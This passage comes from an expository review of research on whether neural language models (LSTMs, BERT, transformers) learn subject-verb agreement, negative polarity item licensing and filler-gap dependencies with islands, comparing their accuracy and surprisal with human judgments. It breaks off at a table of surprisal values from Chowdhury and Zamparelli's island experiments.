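One English example was "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model should prefer "finds" to "find". The sentence is nonsense, so its meaning can't help the model choose the right verb form.

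The language models were LSTMs trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text in each language. The researchers compared them with a 5-gram model, which predicts words from counts of sequences of up to five words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Language | Original sentences tested | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonce | 5-gram, original | 5-gram, nonce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
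| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The 5-gram model did about as well on nonce sentences as a rule of choosing whichever form is more common. The LSTMs' accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on nonce sentences than on ordinary ones, so meaning had helped them, but they were still right far more often than the 5-gram model. The researchers also tested an LSTM limited to five words at a time. Its accuracy on nonce sentences was lower than the full LSTM's by 7 points in Italian and 16 in English, but by only about 3 in Hebrew and Russian. Many of the Hebrew and Russian items may therefore have needed little more than the last few words.

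The English result is the weakest. There are only 41 original sentences, so each one changes accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the nonce sentences are all variations on the same 41. The average also combines two constructions for which accuracy moved in opposite directions. It fell from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonce versions when a clause separated subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when two verbs shared a subject. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low 67.5% to originals such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" is also acceptable as a noun. Random replacement happened to remove much of this ambiguity.

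The researchers also asked native speakers to choose between the singular and plural forms in the Italian sentences. The speakers were right on 94.5% of the originals and 88.4% of the nonce sentences, only two or three percentage points above the LSTM. Some of the errors that the speakers and the LSTM shared are hardly mistakes. In an Italian nonce phrase meaning roughly "orchard of truly pedestrian rules", both chose the plural form of "pedestrian", which agrees with "rules", but the scoring required the singular, which agrees with "orchard".

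*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) varies the method by replacing only the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", and then adding attractors one at a time.

### Why the first language model failed

The two groups had used different test sentences, so nonce sentences alone did not explain the disagreement with the 2016 study. Gulordava and colleagues therefore ran their English LSTM on the 2016 test set, after removing sentences that also occurred in its training text. It did far better than Google's model and nearly as well as the 2016 network trained directly to predict number. They had trained 68 versions per language with different settings and kept the five that predicted text best. They credited this careful tuning for the result, but left open which of the differences mattered.

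Kuncoro and colleagues found that LSTM language models do learn agreement, "provided they have enough capacity". Jia (2019), in a post for a Stanford reading group, compares their 350-unit model with the 50-unit language model of 2016. Error rates fell from 33% to 3.0% with one attractor and from 70% to 13.8% with four. With four attractors, the larger language model even did slightly better than the small network that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically to predict number.

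Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits, so a lower value means better predictions. Kuncoro and colleagues found that going from 50 to 150 units improved agreement considerably but changed perplexity by only about 10%. Hard agreement sentences are too rare to have much influence on an average over all words.

Size cannot be the full explanation, since Google's model was much larger than theirs and still did badly. According to Jia, Kuncoro and colleagues trained a model on the same billion-word collection, mostly news, and it made errors 20% of the time with four attractors. That is worse than the model trained on Wikipedia but much better than Google's. They concluded that the type of text and the training settings also matter.

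They also found a flaw in the evidence for success. In around 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject is also the first noun, so a network could do well just by remembering the first noun. The LSTM made more errors on sentences built to break this connection, so it had apparently learned the shortcut to some extent.

Kuncoro and colleagues got better results still with a recurrent neural network grammar, which groups words into phrases as it reads and summarises each phrase before moving on. Jia gives its error rate with four attractors as 9.4%. An ordinary LSTM did not improve when Kuncoro and colleagues added the same phrase markings to its training text, so the benefit came from the design of the network. Yet the ordinary LSTM had the better perplexity, 72.6 against 77.9. Gulordava and colleagues had found that lower perplexity was associated with better agreement, both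 among their LSTMs and between those and the 5-gram model, but none of their models was designed around phrases.

### Harder sentences, and BERT

By 2019 the new verdict was accepted. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took it as established that LSTMs learn long-distance agreement from ordinary language modelling, and asked how they do it.

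Meanwhile, Marvin and Linzen (2018) had shown in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that this success was limited. They wrote templates for about 350,000 sentence pairs, including constructions rare in Wikipedia. They trained their LSTM on the same English text as Gulordava and colleagues and followed their settings. Goldberg soon tested BERT on most of the same sentences in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on some of the constructions. The BERT scores are for the smaller of its two versions.

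| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | BERT | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to the subject | The author laughs | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| In a clause after another verb | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 83 | 93 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56 | 84 | 88 |
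| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 89 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84 | 95 | 78 |

In these constructions the LSTM was right 84% to 99% of the time when the subject was next to the verb, but close to chance when a phrase or clause came between them. Marvin and Linzen suspect that their sentences were harder than those Gulordava and colleagues could find in a small annotated collection. They also trained an LSTM to label each word's grammatical role while it learned to predict words. This raised accuracy to 74% after a subject relative clause, but only to 57% after an object relative clause.

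The LSTM's accuracy after an object relative clause averaged 50%, the same as guessing, but it varied with whether each noun was singular or plural. When both nouns were singular, as in "The author that the minister likes laughs", the LSTM was right 83% of the time. It was right 50% of the time when both were plural, and 51% with a singular subject and a plural attractor. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh", it was right only 18% of the time. The network seems to have been biased both towards singular verbs and towards agreeing with the nearer noun, and these effects happened to average out at 50%.

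Goldberg had expected BERT to fail because it is a transformer. Transformers have much less built-in information about word order than LSTMs, and an earlier comparison had found that a transformer made three times as many agreement errors as an LSTM. But BERT was right on 96% to 97% of the sentences from the 2016 study, whether they had one attractor or four. On the English nonce sentences, the smaller version of BERT scored 83% and the LSTM scored 74%, although only 72 of the 383 pairs contained an attractor.

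Goldberg acknowledged that these comparisons are loose. BERT was trained on more text, and it uses the words after the verb as well as those before it. Goldberg left out the 2016 and nonce sentences with "is" or "are" because the later words can reveal the subject's number, and also dropped verbs missing from BERT's vocabulary. The larger version of BERT did worse than the smaller one on many of the constructions.

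Ordinary agreement has since become an easy test. The multilingual benchmark *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains more than 128,000 pairs, made automatically from annotated text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models small by current standards, with 125 million parameters, average 95.8% on it across European languages. A high average may again come mainly from easy sentences.

Much larger models still struggled with difficult sentences. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* notes that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, often failed on them. However, the models had seen no examples, whereas people in these experiments usually see some before they start. When Lampinen put two examples in the prompt, the large models' errors on long-distance agreement fell sharply, as Chang and Bergen (2023) report in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than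 250 studies.

### What can a failure at one size show?

Linzen and colleagues wanted to know whether language modelling, as a kind of training, could teach agreement. One language model that learns the rule is enough to show that it can, but a failure shows only that one network did not learn the rule after one course of training. The cause could be the kind of training, the size of the network, the training text, the settings or the way the experimenters tested the network.

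The researchers knew this, so they tested Google's model. But that model differed from theirs in training text, vocabulary and settings as well as size, and nobody had chosen the settings with agreement in mind, so its failure also had several possible causes. The researchers averaged their number-prediction results over 20 runs but trained their own language model only once, because training was slow.

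Testing networks of several sizes is more informative, provided the experimenters use the same text and tune each network separately. If errors fall steadily as the networks grow, we can infer little about larger networks from failure at the smallest size. We have some reason to suspect the design or the training if errors stay level over a wide range of sizes. Kuncoro and colleagues' comparison of 50, 150 and 350 units is a short series of this kind, and it suggested that size was one of the causes.

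The improvement from Marvin and Linzen's LSTM to BERT is much harder to interpret. Accuracy after an object relative clause rose from 50% to 89%, but the network's design, its training text and the test procedure all changed at once. BERT's success showed that a language model can handle most of these sentences, but it did not show which of the changes was responsible.

Later studies confirmed the 2016 findings that attractors cause errors and that an overall score can conceal them. But other researchers overturned the inference that these errors reflect a limit on language modelling in general.

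### How attraction develops during training

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, by Michaelov and Arnett, tested models from the Pythia family at many stages of training. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and each size had ten versions that started from different random numbers. The test sentences resembled "The athlete near the bikes knows", with every combination of singular and plural nouns.

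For "is" and "are", the models went through three phases:

1. They almost always preferred "is", the more common word. They therefore got every sentence with a singular subject right and nearly every one with a plural subject wrong.
2. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose for plural subjects, except where a singular attractor followed. It also fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural attractor, which the models had previously got right.
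3. Accuracy then improved on all types of sentence.

With other verbs, the models went through the same stages but preferred the plural at first, because forms such as "admire" are more common than "admires". The average over all the sentences shows little of this, since it hardly changes at first and then rises, more slowly in the smaller models. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how common each word is, then which pairs of words occur together, and then longer sequences. They describe the study as exploratory, and it covers only English sentences with a prepositional phrase.

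A model that stopped in the second phase would look much like the language model of 2016, doing well on ordinary sentences but making mistakes on those with attractors. A researcher who tested only that version might easily conclude that it could not learn the rule.

### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

People make attraction errors too, even in prepared speeches. Wagers and colleagues give an example based on a 1982 remark by Ronald Reagan: "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand." Plural attractors mislead people much more often than singular ones. The number-prediction LSTM of 2016 showed only a slight difference of this kind, while a simpler recurrent network showed a large one, with an error rate of 60% when there were four plural attractors.

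The attractor's position also matters. In Marvin and Linzen's data, people chose the correct verb slightly less often inside an object relative clause than after it (78% against 85%), while the LSTM was correct much more often inside the clause than after it (84% against 50%). The verb inside the clause is next to its subject. Marvin and Linzen suggest that nearby nouns mislead the network, whereas people confuse the subjects of the two clauses.

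In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*, Arehalli and Linzen used LSTMs to simulate six published experiments on human attraction errors, and the models reproduced some of the effects but not all. More recent studies use surprisal for such comparisons. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) explains that low surprisal at "are" in "The key to the cabinets are rusty" is a model's counterpart of the human error, because the plural attractor "cabinets" has led the model to treat the wrong verb as acceptable.

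*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) measured this in a range of transformers, using sentences about a slogan on a poster. When the subject was singular and the verb wrongly plural, a plural attractor lowered surprisal at the verb by 2.4 bits, making the wrong verb about five times as probable. The effect was much smaller for plural subjects, so these models do show an asymmetry like the human one. Model size made no difference to the attraction effects. There was no evidence of attraction in grammatical sentences.

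In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022), Lasri, Seminck and colleagues collected judgments from 270 people on nine constructions and tested BERT on the same constructions. Both did worse on meaningless sentences, especially those with attractors, and BERT's performance generally dropped more. The same constructions tended to be difficult for both. People also had trouble with some complicated sentences that contained no attractor, which suggests that they and BERT handle agreement differently.

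Making errors similar to people's would not prove that models learn grammar as people do. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks on sentence structures that occur in no natural language and that people struggle to process, and the networks learned agreement in those too.

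## What did negative polarity items add that agreement could not?

Negative polarity items (NPIs) let researchers test whether language models learn a category that depends on meaning, because the expressions that license them have no form in common. Agreement could not test this. Studying the category was difficult because linguists still disagree about what it is.

### What do licensors have in common?

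English speakers accept "any" and "ever" after "not", "nobody" and "rarely", in questions and if-clauses, after "only" and after superlatives ("the best film I have ever seen"). In 1979 the linguist William Ladusaw argued that NPIs need a *downward-entailing* context, in which a statement about a set implies the same statement about any smaller set within it. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, illustrate this with people who have been to Paris, who are a subset of those who have been to France:

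- "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", so the part of the sentence after "haven't" is downward entailing.
- "I have been to France" does not imply "I have been to Paris", so the part after "have" is not.

The account therefore allows "I haven't been to any museums" and rules out "I have been to any museums", which matches what speakers accept.

The entailment account also explains cases with no obvious negation. "Every student left" implies "Every tall student left", and speakers accept "any" in the same position as "tall", that is, modifying "student", as in "Every student with any sense left". But "Every student left" does not imply "Every student left early", and speakers reject "Every student left with any luggage". "Every" therefore licenses an NPI in its own noun phrase but not in the verb phrase.

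Other contexts do not fit. "Most students left" does not imply that most tall students left, yet "most" can be a licensor, as Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) point out in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*. In "Most students with any sense left", for example, it licenses "any". Questions do not fit either, because a question makes no statement from which anything could follow.

In 1994 Anastasia Giannakidou proposed a rival account, in which NPIs need a *non-veridical* context, one that does not guarantee the truth of the statement inside it. "Ann doubts that Bill ate fish" does not imply that Bill ate fish, and "Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish" is acceptable. Questions also fit the account, since "Did Bill eat any fish?" does not imply that he did. However, speakers accept "Only Bob ate any fish", even though "Only Bob ate fish" implies that Bob ate fish. "Only" is a problem for Ladusaw's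 account too, because "Only Bob ate fish" does not imply "Only Bob ate trout", as Bob may not have eaten any trout. In 2019 Warstadt and colleagues wrote that no accepted theory covered all the licensing contexts.

Linguists agree much more about scope. One test suite in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* includes the unacceptable sentence "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck". "No" comes before "any", but its scope ends with the relative clause. The claim about luck is positive, and managers who have had luck have not necessarily had luck at cards.

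### One network, two conclusions

Jumelet and Hupkes tested the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had released. From a large collection of books they extracted about 112,000 sentences in which "not", "never" or "nobody" licensed "any" or a related word such as "anything". They then made three more versions of each sentence:

- Bill did not buy any books. (the original)
- Bill did buy any books. (unacceptable)
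- Bill did not buy some books.
- Bill did buy some books.

The LSTM strongly preferred the original to the version without "not". This comparison alone is weak evidence, because deleting the negation lowered the sentence's probability in 92.7% of cases even when the researchers excluded the NPI from the calculation. Comparing "any" with "some" in the same context is more informative. Without the negation, the LSTM preferred "any" in fewer than a fifth of the sentences. Its preferences weakened as the distance between licensor and NPI grew.

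Jumelet and Hupkes also trained a probe to label each word as before the licensor, the licensor itself, inside its scope, the NPI, or after the scope. The probe labelled 89.7% of words correctly, compared with 72.5% for a similar classifier that received only the sum of fixed vectors for the words. They concluded that the LSTM represented scope, but in the sentences they collected, the negation always licensed the NPI.

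In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) tested the same LSTM and Google's larger one on 26 items, each with four versions: "no" at the start of the main subject, inside a relative clause, in both places, or in neither. A "no" in the main subject lowered the surprisal of "any" and "ever", as it should. A "no" in the relative clause also lowered it, even though it can't license an NPI outside that clause. Futrell and colleagues suggested that the networks might simply have learned that a negative word licenses an NPI anywhere after it.

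Their Japanese experiment reversed the order. The NPI "shika" (roughly "only") comes before the negative verb it requires, and the two must be in the same clause. An LSTM trained on Japanese Wikipedia learned to predict a negative verb after "shika". But when the verb in the right clause was not negative, the network often went on to predict a negative verb in another clause.

The two studies of the English LSTM are compatible. A network that follows the crude rule "expect 'any' after a negative word" would do well on nearly all of Jumelet and Hupkes's comparisons and would make the errors that Futrell and colleagues found. The scope probe's result is harder to explain with this rule, but the network may make little use of the information the probe detected.

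Marvin and Linzen had meanwhile reported that their LSTM could not reliably distinguish licensed from unlicensed NPIs. The design of their test may partly explain this result. *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) notes that the sentences in each pair differ only in the licensor at the start, "No" or "Most", so no earlier words determine which is correct. A comparison of whole sentences therefore also depends on how often sentences begin with "No" or "Most", which has nothing to do with NPIs.

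### Does explicit grammar help?

In *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks would learn scope better if their training text marked the phrases. They trained three networks on the same 950,000 words of news text. The first was an ordinary LSTM. The second was a recurrent neural network grammar, the phrase-building design that Kuncoro and colleagues had found best for agreement. The third was an LSTM that predicted phrase boundaries as well as words but had no special mechanism for combining words into phrases.

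In each item, the researchers checked whether the NPI was more probable after "No senator that supported the measure has" than after "The senator that supported no measure has". For "ever", the recurrent neural network grammar was right 85% of the time, and the LSTM that predicted boundaries was right 88% of the time. Both were significantly better than the ordinary LSTM. For "any", none of the three models was significantly better than chance.

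"Any" was about six times as common as "ever" in the training text, so a lack of examples is not an obvious explanation. Wilcox and colleagues point instead to the word's other uses. In "I will eat anything fried", "anything" means roughly "whatever you like" and needs no licensor. Sentences like this make the rule for "any" harder to learn from text, and make it harder for an experimenter to be sure that a given "any" is an NPI.

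Even for "ever", a "no" in the wrong place lowered surprisal in both networks trained on phrase boundaries, though less than a "no" in the right place did. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that explicit grammar helped but was "not sufficient for clean generalization", at least with so little text.

People sometimes make this error too, accepting an NPI after a "no" that does not license it when they read word by word or have to judge quickly. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this illusion. In all four, a misplaced "no" lowered the surprisal of "ever". The illusion did not appear when the researchers scored the same items by whole-sentence perplexity, probably because the other words that differed between versions also affected that score.

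But the models resemble people only in part. Earlier experiments had found that a misplaced "never" does not mislead people, whereas it lowered surprisal at "ever" in all four models. The models' errors therefore seem unlikely to have quite the same cause as the human ones.

### Five ways to test BERT

By 2019 it was hard to tell whether studies disagreed because of the models or because of the methods. Warstadt and colleagues therefore applied five methods to one model, BERT, and one phenomenon. They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine licensing contexts, with "any" and "ever" as the NPIs. In most of the contexts they varied three things independently. Starting from "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery", for example, they could:

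- replace the licensor, so that "wonder whether" becomes "say that"
- replace the NPI, so that "ever" becomes "often"
- move the adverb out of the licensor's scope, as in "Those boys ever wonder whether …"

These choices give eight sentences, three of which are unacceptable. A model that simply rated sentences with "ever" lower, or sentences with "whether" higher, would get some of them wrong.

Three of the methods used a classifier trained on top of BERT to label sentences as acceptable or not. The other two used BERT's own predictions and activations.

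| Method | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptability judgment | Whether the classifier labels single sentences correctly | Perfect after training on the same context; uneven on contexts missing from the training data |
| Strict minimal pairs | Whether the classifier labels both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect when the pair differed in the NPI, worse when it differed in the licensor or scope |
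| Lenient minimal pairs | Whether the classifier gives the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect in almost every case |
| Filling a blank | Whether BERT itself gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one | 76% to 93% when the blank was the NPI; much more variable when it was the licensor |
| Probing | Whether activations reveal that a licensor is present, that an NPI is present, and that the NPI is in scope | Nearly perfect for the licensor, inconsistent for scope |

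The strict and lenient tests use the same classifier and sentence pairs. Suppose the classifier gives the acceptable sentence a 90% chance of being acceptable and the unacceptable one a 70% chance. It passes the lenient test, because 90 is more than 70, but fails the strict one, because it labels both sentences acceptable. A researcher who ran only the lenient test would have concluded that BERT's knowledge of NPIs was close to perfect.

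Scores on the judgment task depended on which contexts the classifier was trained on. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 1 on every context when trained on that context. When it was trained only on the other eight, it still scored above 0.9 on if-clauses and sentences with "not", but only 0.58 on direct questions such as "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?"

In the probing experiments, a baseline classifier that received word vectors with no information about their order was nearly perfect at detecting licensors and NPIs, so BERT's success at detecting them is not evidence that it represents grammar. Scope does depend on word order, and BERT beat the baseline on it, though not consistently. The blank-filling test could not measure scope because its pairs had to differ in a single word.

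Warstadt and colleagues also gave BERT extra training on grammatical categories, which did not help, although Wilcox and colleagues had found that it helped their much smaller networks. Of the five methods, blank-filling is closest to what BERT does in ordinary use. The classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled sentences, so their scores partly measure how easily BERT can learn the distinction from labels, not only what it had already learned from text. Warstadt and colleagues recommended using several methods together, since a good result on one may hide differences that another would show.

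### Do models treat the contexts as one category?

A model could succeed in all nine contexts by learning nine separate rules. Weber, Bruni and colleagues looked for evidence against this in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021). They trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text and tested them on each context every 100 training batches. If the contexts have something in common, what a model learns from a frequent one should help it with a rare one.

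The contexts that license NPIs differ greatly in frequency. In every 100,000 sentences of the training text, "not" and its equivalents licensed an NPI 712 times, while direct questions did so only 10 times. Weber and colleagues counted how many examples of each context the model saw before reaching 95% of its final accuracy. The model needed fewer examples of rarer contexts (r = 0.89).

This alone does not show transfer between contexts, because by the time a model has seen many examples of a rare context it has also learned a lot of English in general. Weber and colleagues therefore made nine further versions of the training text. In each, they kept the NPIs licensed by one context and swapped sentences containing NPIs licensed by other contexts for neutral sentences of the same length. In seven of the nine contexts, the models trained on all the contexts learned faster and became more accurate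 than those trained on just one, with the largest gains in rare contexts.

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, asked whether what the contexts share is downward entailment. Psychologists had found that people who consider an inference like the one about Paris valid in some context also tend to accept an NPI there. Jumelet and colleagues ran five experiments on LSTMs to look for a similar connection:

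1. They trained a probe to tell downward-entailing contexts from others, using the activations just before the NPI. It was 97% accurate. When they trained it on eight contexts and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 90% for five of the nine and lowest for superlatives, at 66%.
2. They compared the probability of an NPI in matching contexts, such as "ever" after "Did the boy" and after "The boy did". The LSTMs were right 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the context.
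3. They checked whether the LSTMs use the same information as the probe. An LSTM predicts each word with its own set of weights, so the researchers ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how similar their weights were to the probe's. Eleven NPIs had a median rank of 9, close to the top.
4. They removed every sentence with an NPI from the training text and trained new LSTMs. A probe still separated the two kinds of context with 95% accuracy, so it was not just detecting places where NPIs tend to occur.
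5. They removed NPIs from one context at a time. Accuracy on if-clauses, for example, fell from 80% to 65%, but it stayed above chance in every context. The LSTMs had therefore extended the pattern to contexts in which they had never seen an NPI.

The last two experiments are the strongest, because they change what the model could have learned. It is less clear that the shared category is downward entailment. Jumelet and colleagues ask whether the models learned which inferences are valid or some other property that the contexts share, but no experiment tested an inference. The probe's labels also came from the nine contexts in the test data, all of which license NPIs. They counted questions and "only" as downward entailing, although both classifications are disputed. For if-clauses and direct questions, a probe for Giannakidou's non-veridicality could have used the same labels.

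All of these studies treated NPIs as interchangeable. DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*, objected that different NPIs need different contexts. Part of their table, which they adapted from the linguist Jack Hoeksema, shows the variety:

| NPI | Negation | Wh-questions | If-clauses | After "all of the" | After "the only" | Superlatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
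| ever | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| any (as in "any better") | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yet | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| anymore | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| exactly | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

"Exactly" counts as an NPI in sentences such as "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades". Giannakidou and Frans Zwarts had tried to explain the variety by ranking NPIs from weak to strong, with stronger ones needing stricter contexts. If that were right, any context that allows an NPI would also allow every weaker one. Hoeksema's data contradict this, since "yet" is acceptable with superlatives but not in wh-questions, while "any better" is acceptable in wh-questions but not with superlatives.

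DeCarlo and colleagues tested 89 transformers with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They measured how much each context raised the probability of each NPI above its level in a context that licenses no NPIs, and correlated the result with the judgments in the full table of eight NPIs and nine contexts. The models matched the judgments well for "ever" and, surprisingly, for "exactly", perhaps because a rule that allows only negation is easy to learn. If-clauses were among the best contexts for every type of model, possibly because "if" is a clear marker. Models that predict the next word matched the judgments poorly for "yet", and their correlation for indirect wh-questions was close to zero. Larger models did better on some measures, but their results were still uneven.

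A model could still have a general tendency to expect NPIs in certain contexts and learn the details for each word separately. The 2021 experiments are good evidence that LSTMs have such a tendency, but they do not show that a single rule governs every NPI. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found no unified mechanism for NPIs inside the transformers they examined.

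### What counts as a failure?

Linguists agree that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" breaks the rule of agreement, so if a model gives it a higher probability than the version with "are", researchers can go straight to asking why. If a model breaks their rule for negative polarity items, they may first have to ask whether the rule is right.

Direct questions had the lowest accuracy of any context in both Jumelet and colleagues' LSTMs (72%) and Weber and colleagues' (62%), and they were also hard for BERT's classifier when its training data left them out. One explanation is that questions in Wikipedia rarely contain NPIs. Another is that no particular word marks a direct question, so a model has to recognise the word order. A third is that the models had learned Ladusaw's rule exactly, which gives no reason to expect "any" in a question. The low scores would then be a sign that they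 had learned a rule linguists take seriously. But strict downward entailment does not cover "only" either, and Jumelet and colleagues' LSTMs were right on 84% of those pairs, so rarity seems the more likely cause.

The expected answers are also uncertain in some contexts. Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to rate each of 500 of their sentences. Most raters accepted only 55% of the supposedly acceptable sentences with licensors like "every", and 37.5% of the supposedly unacceptable counterparts of if-clauses. When a model's judgements differ from the labels in these contexts, they may match those of many English speakers.

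Scope errors are easier to interpret. Under both Ladusaw's and Giannakidou's accounts, a "no" inside a relative clause cannot license an NPI outside it, and people who accept such sentences when rushed tend to reject them when they have time to think. If a "no" in that position raises the probability of "ever", the model violates every serious version of the rule.

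## What did filler-gap dependencies show about rules that span a whole sentence?

Networks trained only to predict the next word learned that question words and gaps go together. They also learned several islands, which are structures where no gap can occur. Researchers still disagree about whether the networks learned the rule itself. The answer is relevant to the long-running debate about whether grammar is innate.

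### Fillers, gaps and islands

Fillers and gaps require each other, so "I know what the guest brought a cake to the party" is unacceptable because "what" has no gap to fill. An experimenter testing this dependency needs a verb that requires an object, like "bring", because "eat" can appear without one, as in "I know that the guest ate at the party".

The same link occurs outside questions. In "The author, the teacher liked", an example from *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), "the author" is the filler and the gap follows "liked".

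Researchers have tested language models on these types of island:

| Island | Where the gap is | Unacceptable sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wh-island | In a clause that starts with a word like "whether" | I know what Ann said whether the guest brought to the party. |
| Adjunct island | In a clause that adds a time, reason or condition | I know what the host got angry after the guest brought to the party. |
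| Complex noun phrase | In a relative clause | I know what the host thanked the guest who brought to the party. |
| Subject island | In a phrase inside the subject | I know who the portrait by sold for a fortune. |
| Sentential subject | In a clause that serves as the subject | I know what for the guest to bring would be rude. |
| Coordination | In one of two phrases joined by "and" | I know what the guest brought and a cake to the party. |
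| Left branch | At the start of a noun phrase, when the rest stays behind | I know how expensive the guest bought a car. |

The subject island depends only on position. "I know who the museum bought the portrait by" is acceptable because "the portrait by" is the object.

### The licensing interaction

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) used four versions of every item, with and without a filler and with and without a gap, and measured surprisal just after the position of the gap. The four versions were needed to keep ordinary differences between words from distorting the measure. For example, "to" is unlikely straight after "brought" whether or not the model has learned about gaps. The values below are invented to show the calculation, and the measured word is in bold.

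| | Gap | No gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filler | I know what the guest brought **to** the party: 5 bits | I know what the guest brought a cake **to** the party: 6 bits |
| No filler | I know that the guest brought **to** the party: 12 bits | I know that the guest brought a cake **to** the party: 4 bits |

The *licensing interaction* is a difference between two differences:

(S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)) − (S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap))

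= (6 − 4) − (5 − 12) = 9 bits

The filler lowers surprisal by 7 bits when there is a gap, which makes "to" 128 times as probable. When there is no gap, the filler raises surprisal by 2 bits. This second effect is usually smaller because a gap could still come later in the sentence. If "what" also made every later word 1 bit more surprising, both differences would rise by 1 bit and the interaction (currently 2 − (−7)) would stay at 9 bits.

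A model might learn that a gap requires a filler without learning that a filler requires a gap, and a single total can hide this failure. Some later studies, including *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), therefore also analyse the two requirements separately.

Inside an island, the filler should not affect how surprising the gap is, so the interaction should fall towards zero. Suppose the sentences with a gap now have surprisals of 12 bits with the filler and 13 bits without it, and the sentences without a gap both have 5 bits. The interaction is then (5 − 5) − (12 − 13) = 1 bit.

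Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the interaction between filler and gap was significantly smaller than in matching sentences without the island. They did not require the interaction to reach zero, because people don't reject every island violation outright. A network can therefore pass even if the filler still raises the probability it assigns to a gap inside the island.

### What the networks learned

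The researchers tested Google's large LSTM and the smaller one that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, both already used in work on agreement and negative polarity items. Both models showed a clear licensing interaction for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. A 5-gram model had an interaction of exactly zero in all three positions.

The interaction in the LSTMs also hardly changed when the researchers moved the filler and gap further apart by lengthening the subject by up to 12 words. Both networks' predictions also followed the rule that each filler has only one gap. After "I know what devoured", where the subject is already missing, the interaction at a second gap was much weaker.

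The results on islands were mixed:

- Both LSTMs had weaker expectations of a gap inside adjunct clauses.
- The interaction was significantly smaller in seven of eight comparisons involving relative clauses. The exception was Google's model on relative clauses that began with "that" inside a subject.
- Google's model learned wh-islands. The Wikipedia model also had weaker expectations after "whether", but the difference from clauses beginning with "that" fell just short of significance.
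- Neither learned subject islands. Google's model accepted gaps in phrases like "the portrait by" anywhere, while the Wikipedia model treated such phrases as islands even in object position.

Google's model had ten times as much training text as the other but was no closer to human judgments overall.

Three of the same researchers continued the work in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019). The networks learned left-branch islands and, to a lesser degree, coordination islands, but not sentential subject islands. The researchers also found that an earlier word suggesting a man or a woman still affected what the networks expected inside an island, so the networks were not just forgetting everything that came before it.

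### Grammar or difficulty?

In *RNN Simulations of Grammaticality Judgments on Long-distance Dependencies*, Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018) trained their own LSTM on about 136 million words and reached a more sceptical conclusion. The LSTM did well on the basic dependency, ending a question at the gap rather than adding an unwanted object 99.1% of the time.

The network also seemed to have learned islands, since it assigned lower probabilities to questions that violated them. But Chowdhury and Zamparelli then turned these questions, such as "Who has a portrait that showed scared Tim?", into yes/no questions and statements, which have no gap and so cannot violate an island. The table gives the average total surprisal of a sentence, using natural logarithms.

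| Structure | Wh-question | Yes/no question | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase such as "a portrait of …" as object | 51.3 | 45.8 | 36.4 |
| The same phrase as subject | 54.3 | 51.1 | 41.7 |
| Noun with a relative clause as object | 59.1 | 54.4 | 44.0 |
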